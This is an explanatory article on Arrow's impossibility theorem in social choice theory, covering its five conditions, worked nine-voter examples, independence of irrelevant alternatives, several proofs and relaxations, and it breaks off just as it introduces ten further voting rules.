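# Arrow's impossibility theorem and how often voting rules violate its conditions

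## What do Arrow's conditions require of a voting rule?

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. It concerns rules that take every voter's ranking of some alternatives and return a single ranking for the group. With three or more alternatives, no such rule can always satisfy all five of Arrow's conditions, although each looks mild on its own. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, found the result as a graduate student. He published a first version in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) and a fuller one in the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951, revised 1963). He received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1972.

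Arrow's theorem does not show how often a voting rule violates his conditions. A rule fails a condition if it violates it in even one possible election. Measuring how often this happens requires defining a violation, deciding which elections are likely, and then counting. The definition has to follow the exact conditions, because loose paraphrases, especially of one condition, describe different events and lead to different counts.

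### Rankings, and three ways to combine them

In Arrow's framework, each voter ranks the alternatives, which can be candidates, policies, public projects or distributions of income. Each ranking is a weak ordering, meaning that it is complete and transitive and may contain ties. It is complete if the voter can compare any two alternatives. It is transitive if a voter who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings in one election. The voting rule turns a profile into a social ordering, a collective ranking of the same alternatives that must also be a weak ordering.

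Take an electorate of nine, and write ABC for the ranking that puts A first, B second and C third.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | ABC |
| 3 | BCA |
| 2 | CBA |

Plurality ranks one alternative above another when more voters put it first. A has four first places, B three and C two, so the social ordering is ABC. Real plurality elections only name a winner, but Arrow's framework needs the whole ordering. The economist Maskin (2024) explains in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* that Arrow thought of the ordering as a contingency plan, in which society moves to the next choice if the top one turns out not to be feasible.

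The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, gives points for every position. In the definition of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem*, a voter's *j*th choice among *n* alternatives earns *n* − *j* points, which with three alternatives means 2, 1 and 0. A collects 4 × 2 = 8 points. B collects 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12, and C collects 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. The social ordering is BAC. (Some authors start the scale at 1 instead of 0. Every alternative then gains one extra point per ballot, and the order stays the same.)

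Pairwise majority ranks one option above another whenever more voters prefer the first to the second than the second to the first. Of the nine voters, five prefer B to A, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A, so the rule ranks B first, C second, and A third.

The same nine ballots yield three different orders. Borda and pairwise majority both rank B first but disagree about who comes second. The plurality winner is the candidate whom a majority of voters rank last, because those five voters split their first-place votes between B and C.

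Pairwise majority decides each comparison using only voters' preferences between the two candidates, but the results can form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785. In an example with three voters, the rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third voters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the group has no coherent ranking even though every voter does. Plurality and Borda both return a three-way tie on these ballots, which is unhelpful but legitimate because a tie, unlike a cycle, is an ordering.

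Arrow opened the 1950 paper with this example, using disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three alternatives. He thought the same pattern had occurred "in a pure form" in recent Congresses, which had faced three options on federal aid to education: no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Condorcet, Borda and later writers such as Charles Dodgson and Duncan Black studied how particular rules behaved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow's innovation was to write down properties that a rule might need to have and ask which rules have them. This approach covers rules that nobody has yet invented, and it also applies beyond elections. Economists at the time compared policies by checking whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers. Arrow pointed out that this test can also give contradictory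 results, favouring one state of the economy over another and the other over the first. He wanted to show that such difficulties are general.

### The five conditions

Arrow's problem starts with a fixed set of alternatives and a fixed, finite list of voters. Someone then chooses a rule before the voters give their preferences. The rule is therefore like a lookup table that lists a social result for each possible profile of preferences, and Arrow's conditions are requirements on the whole table.

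For the formal statements, let X be the set of alternatives. Write x Rᵢ y when voter *i* ranks x at least as high as y, and x Pᵢ y when voter *i* ranks x strictly higher. The rule *f* turns a profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) into a social relation R, and P is the strict part of R. The modern conditions, in the form the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, are these:

- Unrestricted domain: *f* has a value for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of weak orderings of X.
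- Social ordering: for every profile in the domain, R is a weak ordering of X.
- Unanimity (also "weak Pareto"): for every profile in the domain and all x and y, if x Pᵢ y for every voter *i*, then x P y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter *i* such that, for every profile in the domain and all x and y, x Pᵢ y implies x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): for all x and y and any two profiles in the domain, if each voter ranks x against y the same way in both profiles, then R ranks x against y the same way in both.

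Unrestricted domain requires a voting rule to give a result for every possible profile, meaning every combination of the voters' preference orderings. Three alternatives have 13 weak orderings: six without ties, three with a tie for first place, three with a tie for last, and one with all three tied. Three voters can therefore produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, and nine voters can produce more than ten billion. The condition covers all preferences over a given set of alternatives, so a rule need not work for every possible set.

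Social ordering requires each of those results to be a ranking. For Condorcet's profile, which is one of the 2,197, pairwise majority returns a cycle rather than a ranking, so it cannot satisfy both unrestricted domain and social ordering.

Arrow first justified requiring an ordering by saying that a collective choice should "reflect rational choice-making". The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this applied a property of individuals to groups without justification. In the 1963 edition, Arrow gave a different reason, also reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: with a transitive ordering, the group's choice does not depend on the path taken to reach it. Condorcet's voters show how the path can matter without one. Suppose they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. If A meets B first, A survives and loses to C. If B meets C first, B survives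 and loses to A. If C meets A first, C survives and loses to B. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can decide the outcome.

The transitivity requirement can be weakened slightly to cover only strict social preference, not indifference. This preserves path independence. But Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules that meet this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a fixed group gets its way whenever all its members strictly agree, and each member can block any strict social preference that goes against his or her own. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member.

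Unanimity constrains the rule only when every voter strictly prefers one alternative to another. It has no effect in the nine-voter profile, because there is no pair on which all nine voters agree. Arrow thought nobody could dispute the condition except "on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". There has still been some dispute. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that unanimity and unrestricted domain together conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preference prevails.

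Non-dictatorship rules out any voter whose strict preferences the social ordering follows in every profile. A single election cannot show that a voter is a dictator. Pairwise majority ranked the options BCA for the nine voters, which matched the preferences of three of them, but none of the three is a dictator because in other profiles the other eight voters would outvote each of them. Even under a dictator in Arrow's sense, other people's preferences can still matter where the dictator is indifferent.

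The non-dictatorship condition depends on unrestricted domain to have its intended meaning, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A committee of three votes by pairwise majority, and one member, Zelig, always adopts the opinions of whoever sits nearest. In every profile that can arise, he has at least one ally and is therefore on the winning side. This formally makes him a dictator, even though he leads nobody. Unrestricted domain removes this oddity by allowing every profile, so that a dictator must prevail even when everyone else disagrees.

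The number of conditions varies between texts. Maskin lists four: unrestricted domain, unanimity, non-dictatorship and IIA. The Stanford list adds a fifth, social ordering. Arrow included this requirement in his definition of a rule, which he called a "social welfare function": a process that gives a social *ordering* for each set of individual orderings. On that definition, a procedure that sometimes yields a cycle is not a rule for the profiles where it does so. The Stanford list states the requirement separately so that one can ask what happens without it. This choice changes how people describe the same defect. Because majority rule can produce Condorcet's cycle, Maskin writes that it violates unrestricted domain, while an author with five conditions would usually say that it violates social ordering.

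Arrow's 1950 paper also has five conditions, but they are a different five. In place of unanimity, it has two conditions. The first is that if an alternative rises or stays put in everyone's ranking and nothing else changes, it must remain socially preferred to every alternative it was preferred to before. The second is that the rule must not be "imposed", meaning that voters must be able to reverse the social ranking of any pair of alternatives. Together with IIA, these imply unanimity. Since the rule is not imposed, some profile puts x socially above y. If every voter in that profile moves x to the top of their ranking, x stays socially above y by the first condition. Everyone now prefers x to y, so by IIA, x must be socially above y in every other profile where everyone prefers x to y. The 1963 edition restated the conditions, and unanimity has replaced the older pair since then.

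### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) contributes most to the impossibility result, and readers misstate it more often than any other condition. It requires the social ranking of A and B to depend only on how each voter ranks A against B. A voting rule violates IIA if other changes in voters' rankings can change the social ranking of A and B while every voter's preference between the two stays the same.

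In the nine-voter example, the two voters who ranked CBA now switch to BCA.

| | Original profile | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 4 ABC, 3 BCA, 2 CBA | 4 ABC, 5 BCA |
| Voters preferring A to B | 4 | 4 |
| Voters preferring B to A | 5 | 5 |
| First places for A, B, C | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 5, 0 |
| Plurality ordering | ABC | BAC |

The same four voters still prefer A to B, and the same five still prefer B to A. Yet plurality ranked A above B before the switch and ranks B above A after it, so it breaks IIA. The ranking changed because the two voters moved their first places from C to B, and first-place counts don't distinguish a new opinion about C from a new opinion about A. Pairwise majority puts B ahead of A by five to four in both columns. The margin must be the same in both because the count uses only each voter's preference between A and B.

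Showing that the rule violates IIA took two profiles, because IIA restricts how a rule's results for different profiles relate. Each column on its own is an ordinary election with an ordinary result. By contrast, one bad result is enough to show that a rule violates unanimity or social ordering.

The word "irrelevant" in "independence of irrelevant alternatives" is misleading, because it covers every alternative outside the pair being compared, even a candidate with a third of the vote. People disagree about whether a voting rule should ignore such a candidate when ranking the other two, but that is a separate question from what the condition means.

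IIA applies when each voter has the same preference between x and y in both profiles, with strict preference and indifference counted as different. The condition becomes stronger if it instead says that whenever the same voters rank x at least as high as y in both profiles, the group must rank x at least as high as y in both or in neither. This is because "at least as high" covers both strict preference and indifference. Suppose a committee wants to adopt a reform when everyone strictly prefers it and to rank the status quo higher when everyone is indifferent. Every member ranks the reform at least as high as the status quo in both situations, so the stronger condition forbids the committee's policy. IIA permits it because the members' preferences over the pair differ between the two situations.

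IIA does not require a rule to treat every pair of alternatives the same way. A rule could decide between A and B by simple majority and between A and C by a two-thirds vote and still satisfy IIA. It could also take account of facts other than preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two transfers, one from a rich man to a poor man and the other from a poor man to a rich man. The pattern of preferences may be the same in both cases, since each man wants more for himself, but a rule that satisfies IIA may still approve the first transfer and reject the second.

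Many people explain IIA quite differently, by deleting a candidate. In Darlington (2017), a voting system violates the criterion if the winner may change when officials recount the votes after a loser drops out. This is the idea behind the everyday term "spoiler". It is close to Arrow's condition, and Arrow himself is partly to blame for people confusing the two.

To motivate IIA, Arrow imagined an election in which a candidate dies after voters have filed their ranked lists. He argued that society should go through the lists "blotting out completely the dead candidate's name" and apply the procedure to the names that remain. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He then introduced a second version of the requirement with the words "alternatively stated", this time as a condition on two sets of individual orderings that agree on the surviving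 candidates.

The two statements are not equivalent. A candidate's death need not change anyone's preferences, even those of the voters who liked him best. The story therefore involves one profile and the loss of a candidate, whereas IIA concerns two profiles with the same candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example apparently fails to illustrate IIA. It also describes a long dispute over the point, in which Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his condition for another, and Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended a contrary view in 1991.

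The nine-voter example illustrates the ambiguity. Suppose that C dies after the poll. We could keep the plurality ordering already computed, ABC, and cross out C, which leaves A on top. Or we could cross C off every ballot and count again, so that the two CBA votes go to B and B wins by five to four. Arrow's general account of social choice matches the first method, since society forms one ordering of everything conceivable and then picks the highest item available. With this method, removing a losing candidate can never change the winner under any voting rule, because the top item stays on top when a lower one is removed. Yet plurality still violates IIA. The blotted ballots, however, call for a recount, which applies the rule to a shorter list of candidates, and a condition on a fixed list does not cover that change.

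A rule can also satisfy IIA and still change its winner when a losing candidate withdraws. Suppose a rule copies the first voter's ranking when three candidates stand and the second voter's when two stand. For any fixed list of candidates, it satisfies IIA trivially because it copies a single voter's ranking. But if the first voter ranks the candidates ABC and the second ranks them BAC, A wins when all three stand and B wins if C withdraws.

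Such a procedure is perverse, and for ordinary rules there is a sensible way to connect the two. Maskin keeps the list of candidates fixed and treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. In the nine-voter case, C moves to the bottom of every ballot, which leaves four voters with ABC and five with BAC. Plurality now puts B ahead by five to four, just as the recount did. This turns the removal of C into a comparison of two profiles. Every voter ranks A and B the same way in both, so IIA applies directly.

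The same change fixes another of Arrow's examples. Suppose a rule gives four candidates 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place on each ballot. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. Arrow deleted y, whom all three voters rank below x, and found that x and z then tie. This shows only the effect of deleting a candidate. If y is instead moved to the bottom of every ballot, the rule breaches IIA in the strict sense, because x and z then have 10 points each although no voter has changed how they rank x against z.

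So if a candidate whom everyone ranks last has no effect on how a rule ranks the others, any removal that changes the winner shows that the rule violates IIA. But an election can be part of an IIA violation even when no removal changes its winner. In the nine-voter example after the switch, with four ABC and five BCA, B wins under plurality and would still win if either A or C withdrew. A search for spoilers would find nothing wrong with this election, although comparing it with the election before the switch shows that plurality violates IIA.

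### Why every profile, and why only rankings

Two of the framework's features limit what the theorem can apply to, and Arrow gave reasons for both.

Arrow justified unrestricted domain in his book by arguing that if the choice of rule is not to depend on knowing people's tastes beforehand, the rule must work for every logically possible set of orderings. When something is known about those tastes in advance, the rule doesn't need to handle cases that will never come up. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of his own slice, no one will prefer a smaller slice. If voters all see the candidates as points along one line and prefer those nearer to themselves, many sets of orderings are ruled out and cycles become much harder to produce.

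In his 1950 paper, Arrow required a voting rule to handle every "admissible" profile of preferences, rather than every logically possible one, and argued that a natural restriction, pure self-interest, achieves little. Suppose two people divide ten units of each of two goods, and the first person can receive 5 units of the first good and 1 of the second, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, with the remainder going to the other person. No option gives either person at least as much of both goods as another option does, so each of them may rank the three in any order, even if purely self-interested. If there were only one good, self-interest would determine both rankings, because each person would rank the options by the amount they received. Full freedom of preference over some three alternatives is enough for the theorem's impossibility result, even if preferences over the rest follow a pattern.

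The case for a wide domain seems stronger for elections than for pies, since officials adopt a voting rule long before anyone knows the candidates or the electorate. Strictly, Arrow's framework does not describe this situation, because it holds candidates and voters fixed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if no rule is satisfactory even for one fixed slate and electorate, it is hard to see how a rule could be satisfactory for a succession of them.

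The restriction to rankings has a different source, Arrow's doubt that strength of preference can be compared between people. A ballot marked ABC records that the voter prefers A to B, but not by how much. In the nine-voter example, the profile would be the same whether the four ABC voters adored A and despised B or barely saw a difference. Arrow left this information out on purpose. He called utility a psychic magnitude in a person's mind, and wrote that it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to the utility of another. Even if each voter had a meter for the strength of his or her own preferences, there would be no way to compare one voter's reading with another's.

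Maskin adds that an observer can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering both and seeing which one the person takes, but no comparable experiment reveals how strong the preference is. Economists do derive numbers from people's choices among lotteries, but these measure attitude to risk, and it is doubtful that this should affect the weight of a person's vote. Voters would also have reason to exaggerate the strength of their preferences. With only two alternatives, they could always gain by doing so, whereas they would gain nothing by lying about their ranking.

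IIA also prevents a voting rule from inferring strength of preference from where voters rank other alternatives. The Borda count in effect does this by treating a voter who ranks C between A and B as having a stronger preference between A and B than a voter who ranks them next to each other. Under IIA, the position of C cannot affect the comparison of A and B. Arrow accordingly read his conditions as excluding comparisons of utility between people, whether by direct measurement or by reference to other alternatives.

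The theorem does not cover the large class of voting methods in which voters grade or score each candidate, because these methods use more information than rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Arrow's failure to consider grades as an oversight, and grading as one way to escape his result.

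## Why can no ranked voting rule meet all the conditions?

No rule satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions when there are a finite number of voters and three or more alternatives. An equivalent statement is easier to prove: if a rule returns a social ordering for every profile and satisfies unanimity and IIA, then one of the voters is a dictator.

According to *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024), most proofs take one of two routes. Arrow's route starts with a group of voters who can settle comparisons and shrinks that group until one voter remains. The other, which dates from 1980, is to find a pivotal voter, someone whose change of ballot changes the social ordering, and show that this voter is a dictator. Arrow's route makes it easier to see what each condition contributes.

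### The proof by decisive groups

Suppose a voting rule returns a social ordering for every profile and satisfies unanimity and IIA. A group of voters is decisive for A over B if the rule ranks A strictly above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A to B, whatever the other voters prefer. Under pairwise majority with nine voters, for example, any five voters are decisive for every pair.

The proof also needs a weaker property. A group wins A over B against opposition if the rule ranks A above B whenever all the group's members prefer A to B and all other voters prefer B to A. Under IIA, one profile is enough to establish this, because if the rule ranks A above B in one profile with these preferences between A and B, it does so in every such profile.

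The first thing to prove is that power over one pair spreads to all pairs. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, calls this the contagion lemma. Suppose a group G wins A over B against opposition. Take a third alternative, C, and consider this profile:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | ABC |
| Everyone else | B above both A and C, with A and C in any order |

- A ranks above B socially, because G wins that comparison against opposition.
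- B ranks above C by unanimity, since every voter prefers B to C.
- A therefore ranks above C by transitivity.
- By IIA, the social ranking of A and C depends only on how voters compare those two. The members of G prefer A to C, and the others may have any view. So G is decisive for A over C.

A mirror-image profile lets us replace A instead of B. The members of G rank CAB, and everyone else puts A below both B and C but may rank B and C in either order. The rule ranks C above A by unanimity and A above B because G is decisive for A over B, so it ranks C above B by transitivity. By IIA, G is decisive for C over B.

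G can therefore exchange either alternative in its pair for a third one. Repeated exchanges lead from A over B to A over C, then to B over C, then to B over A, and in the same way to every other pair. So a group that wins against opposition on one pair is decisive for all pairs. The proof uses B's position on the ballots only to establish the result for A and C, and by IIA that result holds wherever voters rank B.

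The next part shows that a decisive group always contains a smaller one. Miku (2022), in *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma*, calls this group contraction. Take a decisive group with at least two members and split it into two non-empty parts, H and K. Then give the voters these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| H | ABC |
| K | CAB |
| Everyone else | BCA |

This is Condorcet's three-voter profile with groups in place of the individual voters. Everyone in H and K prefers A to B, and together they are decisive, so A ranks above B. The social ordering must also compare B with C, which leaves two possibilities:

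- C ranks above B. Only the members of K prefer C to B, so K has won this comparison against opposition.
- B ranks at least as high as C. Since A ranks above B, transitivity puts A above C. Only the members of H prefer A to C, so H has won this comparison against opposition.

In both cases one part has won a comparison against everyone else, and by the contagion lemma that part is decisive for every pair.

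By unanimity, the group of all voters is decisive. We can split this group, keep a decisive part, and repeat until only one voter remains. Each split leaves a smaller group, so nine voters require at most eight splits. The remaining voter is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator, which completes the proof.

Pairwise majority avoids this concentration of power only by producing a cycle. For example, among nine voters, a majority of five might split into three who rank ABC and two who rank CAB, while the other four rank BCA. A then beats B by five to four, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by six to three. Neither part of the majority has gained power, but the proof excludes this outcome because a social ordering cannot contain a cycle.

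### A shorter proof with plus and minus signs

Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, gives a much shorter proof by writing each voter's ranking of A, B and C as three signs, x, y and z. The sign x is + if the voter prefers A to B, y is + if the voter prefers B to C, and z is + if the voter prefers C to A. Otherwise, each sign is −. The signs + and − stand for the numbers 1 and −1. For example, the ranking ABC becomes (+, +, −). Six of the eight possible triples correspond to rankings. The other two, (+, +, +) and (−, −, −), are cycles, so no voter can have them.

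An election is then a table of signs with one row per voter and columns x, y and z. Under IIA, the social comparison of A and B depends only on column x. Mossel also assumes that the same function *f* turns each column into one sign. The result is the triple *f*(x), *f*(y), *f*(z), which is a ranking unless all three signs are equal.

The theorem in this form is that if *f* never produces a cycle, then *f* always copies one particular voter's sign or always reverses it. To prove this, suppose *f* never produces a cycle. Then *f* cannot be constant, because it would return three equal signs every time. Now suppose *f* depends on at least two voters, and call two of them voters 1 and 2. Then there are signs x₂, …, xₙ for which changing x₁ changes *f*(x), and signs y₁, y₃, …, yₙ for which changing y₂ changes *f*(y). Fix all of these, and fill in the last column with z₁ = −y₁ and zᵢ = −xᵢ for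 every other voter.

Every row now contains both a plus and a minus, whatever the values of x₁ and y₂, so every row is a real ranking. The last column is complete, so *f*(z) is fixed. We can choose x₁ so that *f*(x) = *f*(z), and y₂ so that *f*(y) = *f*(z). The three signs are then equal and the result is a cycle, which contradicts the assumption. So *f* depends on only one voter, and a non-constant function of one sign can only copy it or reverse it.

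The recipe works on majority rule with three voters. Voter 1 can tip column x if the other two signs are + and −, and voter 2 can tip column y in the same way. Filling in the table gives this profile:

| Voter | x | y | z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | + | − | BAC |
| 2 | + | − | − | ACB |
| 3 | − | − | + | CBA |

Each column has two minuses, so the majority ranks B above A, C above B and A above C.

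The short proof is less general. It covers three alternatives and ballots without ties, and its conclusion allows a reversed dictator, a voter whose every preference is reversed in the social ranking. Mossel does not assume unanimity, which would exclude the reversed dictator. The function *f* also cannot return a tie, but Grossi shows that this restriction loses no generality when ballots are strict and the rule satisfies unanimity and IIA. Suppose A and B tied in some profile. If C is inserted so that voters who prefer A to B rank ACB and the rest rank CBA, everyone prefers C to B, so C ranks above B and hence above A. If C is instead inserted so that the same voters rank ABC and the rest rank BCA, everyone prefers B to C, so B ranks above C and hence A does too. The same voters prefer A to C in both cases, yet the social ranking of A and C changes, which violates IIA.

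IIA by itself allows a rule to treat pairs differently, so Mossel also proves a version with a separate function for each of the three pairs. If the functions never produce a cycle, either all three depend on the same single voter, or two of them are constant with opposite signs. In the second case, one alternative might always come last while the voters choose freely between the other two. Unanimity rules out this case because it excludes constant functions.

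D'Antoni explains why assuming a single function for every pair adds almost nothing to the other conditions. Suppose that one group of voters prefers both A and C to B, while everyone else prefers B to both. Everyone could also prefer C to A, or everyone could prefer A to C. If society ranked A above B and B above C, a unanimous preference for C over A would create a cycle. If it ranked C above B and B above A, a unanimous preference for A over C would create one. So the group must win both comparisons or lose both. Similar arguments cover the other pairs, so equal treatment of pairs follows from the other conditions.

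### What recent proofs make clearer

Students usually learn Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, but the standard proofs conclude that the rule has a dictator, not that it produces a cycle. D'Antoni instead starts with any non-dictatorial rule that compares alternatives pair by pair and respects unanimity, and finds a profile for which that rule produces a cycle.

With three voters and strict rankings of three alternatives, the theorem can be proved by checking a short list of rules. There are 6²¹⁶ ways to assign a social ranking to every profile, a number with 169 digits. D'Antoni reduces these to eight by imposing IIA, unanimity and the equal treatment of alternatives that follows from them. Three of the eight are dictatorships. Two others are majority rule and a minority rule that sides with the lone dissenter unless all three voters agree, and Condorcet's profile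 produces a cycle under both. The last three each contradict one particular voter except when the vote is unanimous. If that voter ranks CBA and the others rank BCA and CAB, the social ranking puts A above B and B above C, but it must also put C above A because all three voters do, which creates a cycle.

The list grows quickly, to 128 candidate rules for four voters and 32,768 for five, but D'Antoni's method works for any number of voters. It starts with a smallest group that can win a comparison against opposition. If the group has several members, the method splits it in two and gives the two parts and the outsiders the rankings ABC, CAB and BCA, as in the proof by decisive groups. If the group has one member who is not a dictator, some group without that voter can also win a comparison, and a unanimous third comparison completes the cycle.

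Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend this method to ballots with ties and prove that any rule meeting all the conditions except transitivity must produce, for some profile, a cycle that runs through every alternative. This result is stronger because a cycle among only A, B and C might do little harm if a fourth alternative beats all three, since society would still have a clear first choice. When the cycle includes every alternative, none beats all the others. The theorem does not show how common such profiles are.

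*Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) separates what makes a rule dictatorial from why unanimity and IIA force a rule to be dictatorial. It calls a profile dictatorial if the social ranking matches some voter's ranking and no voter with a different ranking can change the social ranking alone. For a finite electorate with strict rankings, a rule is dictatorial exactly when all its profiles are, whether or not it satisfies unanimity or IIA. If the rule satisfies IIA, any non-dictatorial profile can be turned into one where unanimity fails.

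The last step of Bonifacio's proof is easy to follow with three alternatives. Suppose the social ranking is ABC but no voter has that ranking. Change every ACB ballot to CAB and every BAC ballot to BCA. Neither change affects how anyone compares A with B or B with C, so by IIA the social ranking is still ABC. But every ballot is now BCA, CAB or CBA, so all voters prefer C to A while society ranks A above C.

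### Why each condition is needed

Arrow's theorem needs all five of its conditions, because for each one there is a rule that violates it and satisfies the other four.

- Pairwise majority violates only social ordering, or only unrestricted domain if it gives no result where its comparisons fail to form an ordering.
- A fixed ranking, which returns ABC whatever the ballots contain, violates only unanimity. It satisfies IIA because its results never change, and it has no dictator because it overrules any voter who prefers C to A.
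- A rule that copies the first voter's ballot violates only non-dictatorship.
- The Borda count violates only IIA. Its totals always form an ordering, and if every voter prefers A to B, then A earns more points than B on every ballot. (Tied alternatives on a ballot share the points for their places.)

The Borda count shows where the proof by decisive groups fails without IIA. With nine voters and three alternatives, any seven voters are decisive. If all seven rank A above B, they give A a lead of at least seven points, and the other two voters can give B at most four points back. Suppose four of the seven rank ABC, the other three rank CAB, and the remaining two voters rank BCA. A gets 11 points and B and C get 8 each, so A beats C even though only the first four voters prefer A to C. Under IIA, that single win would make the four decisive over every pair. But if the four switch to BAC and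 the other five switch to CBA, C beats A by 10 points to 4, although no voter has changed sides between A and C.

The theorem also needs a third alternative, the C used in both the contagion lemma and the splitting argument. With only two alternatives, IIA requires only that the rule take account of voters' preferences between them, cycles are impossible, and majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. Kenneth May proved a stronger result in 1952. As Grossi presents it, with an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats voters alike, treats the two alternatives alike, and never turns a winner into a loser when it gains support.

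May argues by contradiction. Suppose that A has three supporters among five voters, but B wins. If the rule treats the alternatives alike, A must win when it has two supporters and B has three. If the rule also treats voters alike, it doesn't matter which two voters support A. If one more voter then switches to A, A must still win, since gaining support cannot hurt it. But A now has three supporters, and we assumed that B wins in that case.

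The proof by decisive groups uses the fact that there are finitely many voters only at the end, when repeated splitting has to reach a single voter. With infinitely many voters, the splitting may never reach one, and Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that Arrow's conditions are then compatible. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, explains this result through the work of Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann, who showed that the decisive groups always form an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a way of deciding which groups count as large. The whole electorate is large, any group that contains a large group is large, the overlap of two large groups is large, and exactly one of any group and its complement is large.

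In a finite electorate, every ultrafilter consists of all the groups that contain one particular voter, who is the dictator. An infinite electorate also has ultrafilters that contain no finite group. To build a voting rule from one of these, we divide the voters into blocs that rank the alternatives identically. With three alternatives there are at most 13 blocs, and exactly one belongs to the ultrafilter. Society adopts that bloc's ranking. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, and no individual is a dictator because the chosen bloc can consist of different people in different profiles.

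Nobody could run an election this way, even with infinitely many voters. Eastaugh notes that the standard axioms of set theory prove that such ultrafilters exist only if they include the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without showing how to construct them. The rule remains impractical even if it is restricted to groups that a computer program can describe. H. Reiju Mihara showed that a non-dictatorial rule for such a society would contain enough information to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

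### Asking less of the social ordering

Social ordering may seem the easiest condition to relax. The philosopher Frederic Schick questioned whether rational social indifference has to be transitive. If it doesn't, a society could be indifferent between A and B and between B and C but still prefer A to C. This would block the splitting argument, in which A ranks above B and the proof relies on A also ranking above C, even when B and C tie. If only strict preference has to be transitive, A need not rank above C in that case, and neither part of the group has to become decisive.

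Non-dictatorial rules then exist. Amartya Sen gave an example in 1969, the Pareto-extension rule, which declares a tie whenever two voters strictly disagree about a pair. In *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, Duddy and Piggins (2016) illustrate it with a profile that amounts to three voters ranking ABC, BAC and ACB. The voters disagree about A and B and about B and C, so both pairs tie. All three prefer A to C, so A ranks above C. Social indifference is not transitive here, but strict social preference is, because the rule ranks one option above another only when the voters agree.

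Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969–70 in response to Schick's proposal, shows that every rule of this kind is an oligarchy, with society indifferent whenever the oligarchs' strict preferences conflict. The method of decisive groups is enough to prove this. The contagion lemma still holds, because it uses only strict preferences. Now suppose that G and H are both decisive, and take the following profile, which Grossi uses to show that decisive groups form an ultrafilter:

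| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | ABC |
| In G only | CAB |
| In H only | BCA |
| In neither | CBA |

Suppose all of G prefers A to B and all of H prefers B to C. Because G and H are decisive, the rule ranks A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Only voters in both groups prefer A to C. If there were no such voters, ranking A above C would violate unanimity, so the groups must overlap. The overlap is decisive because the rule followed its preference for A over C despite opposition. With finitely many voters, the overlap of all decisive groups is also decisive, and its members are the oligarchs.

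We still have to show that each oligarch has a veto. Suppose that an oligarch prefers A to B, but society ranks B above A. We can insert C without changing anyone's comparison of A and B, so that the oligarch ranks A above C and C above B, while all other voters rank C below both A and B. Society still ranks B above A by IIA, and it ranks A above C by unanimity, so it ranks B above C. Only the oligarch prefers C to B, so all the other voters together have won a comparison against opposition and are therefore decisive. This is impossible, because every decisive group contains every oligarch.

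Gibbard thought an oligarchy of any size little better than a dictatorship. A small one can impose its will on everyone else, while a large one seldom agrees. Under the Pareto-extension rule, every voter is an oligarch, and "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy". Letting society leave some pairs unranked also results in an oligarchy if social preference must still be fully transitive, according to a theorem by John Weymark that Duddy and Piggins report. The unranked pairs are those on which the oligarchs conflict.

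An even weaker requirement is that strict social preferences contain no cycles. Blair and Pollak (1982) showed that if a rule meets this requirement along with unrestricted domain, unanimity and IIA, and there are more alternatives than voters, at least one voter can veto some minimum number of pairwise decisions. As the number of alternatives grows without limit, the share of pairs that some voter can veto approaches 100%.

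## Which condition does each common voting rule break?

Arrow's theorem guarantees that every voting rule breaks at least one condition, but it doesn't specify which. Rules that people use or seriously propose have no dictator, and nearly all of them return an ordering for every profile, so they mostly break IIA and, in some cases, unanimity. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, by Pandit and Cutrone, lists the conditions that can be violated by thirteen rules, including plurality, the Borda count and pairwise majority.

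### The ten other rules

The list below defines the other ten and gives each one's result in the earlier nine-voter election, where four voters rank ABC, three rank BCA and two rank CBA.

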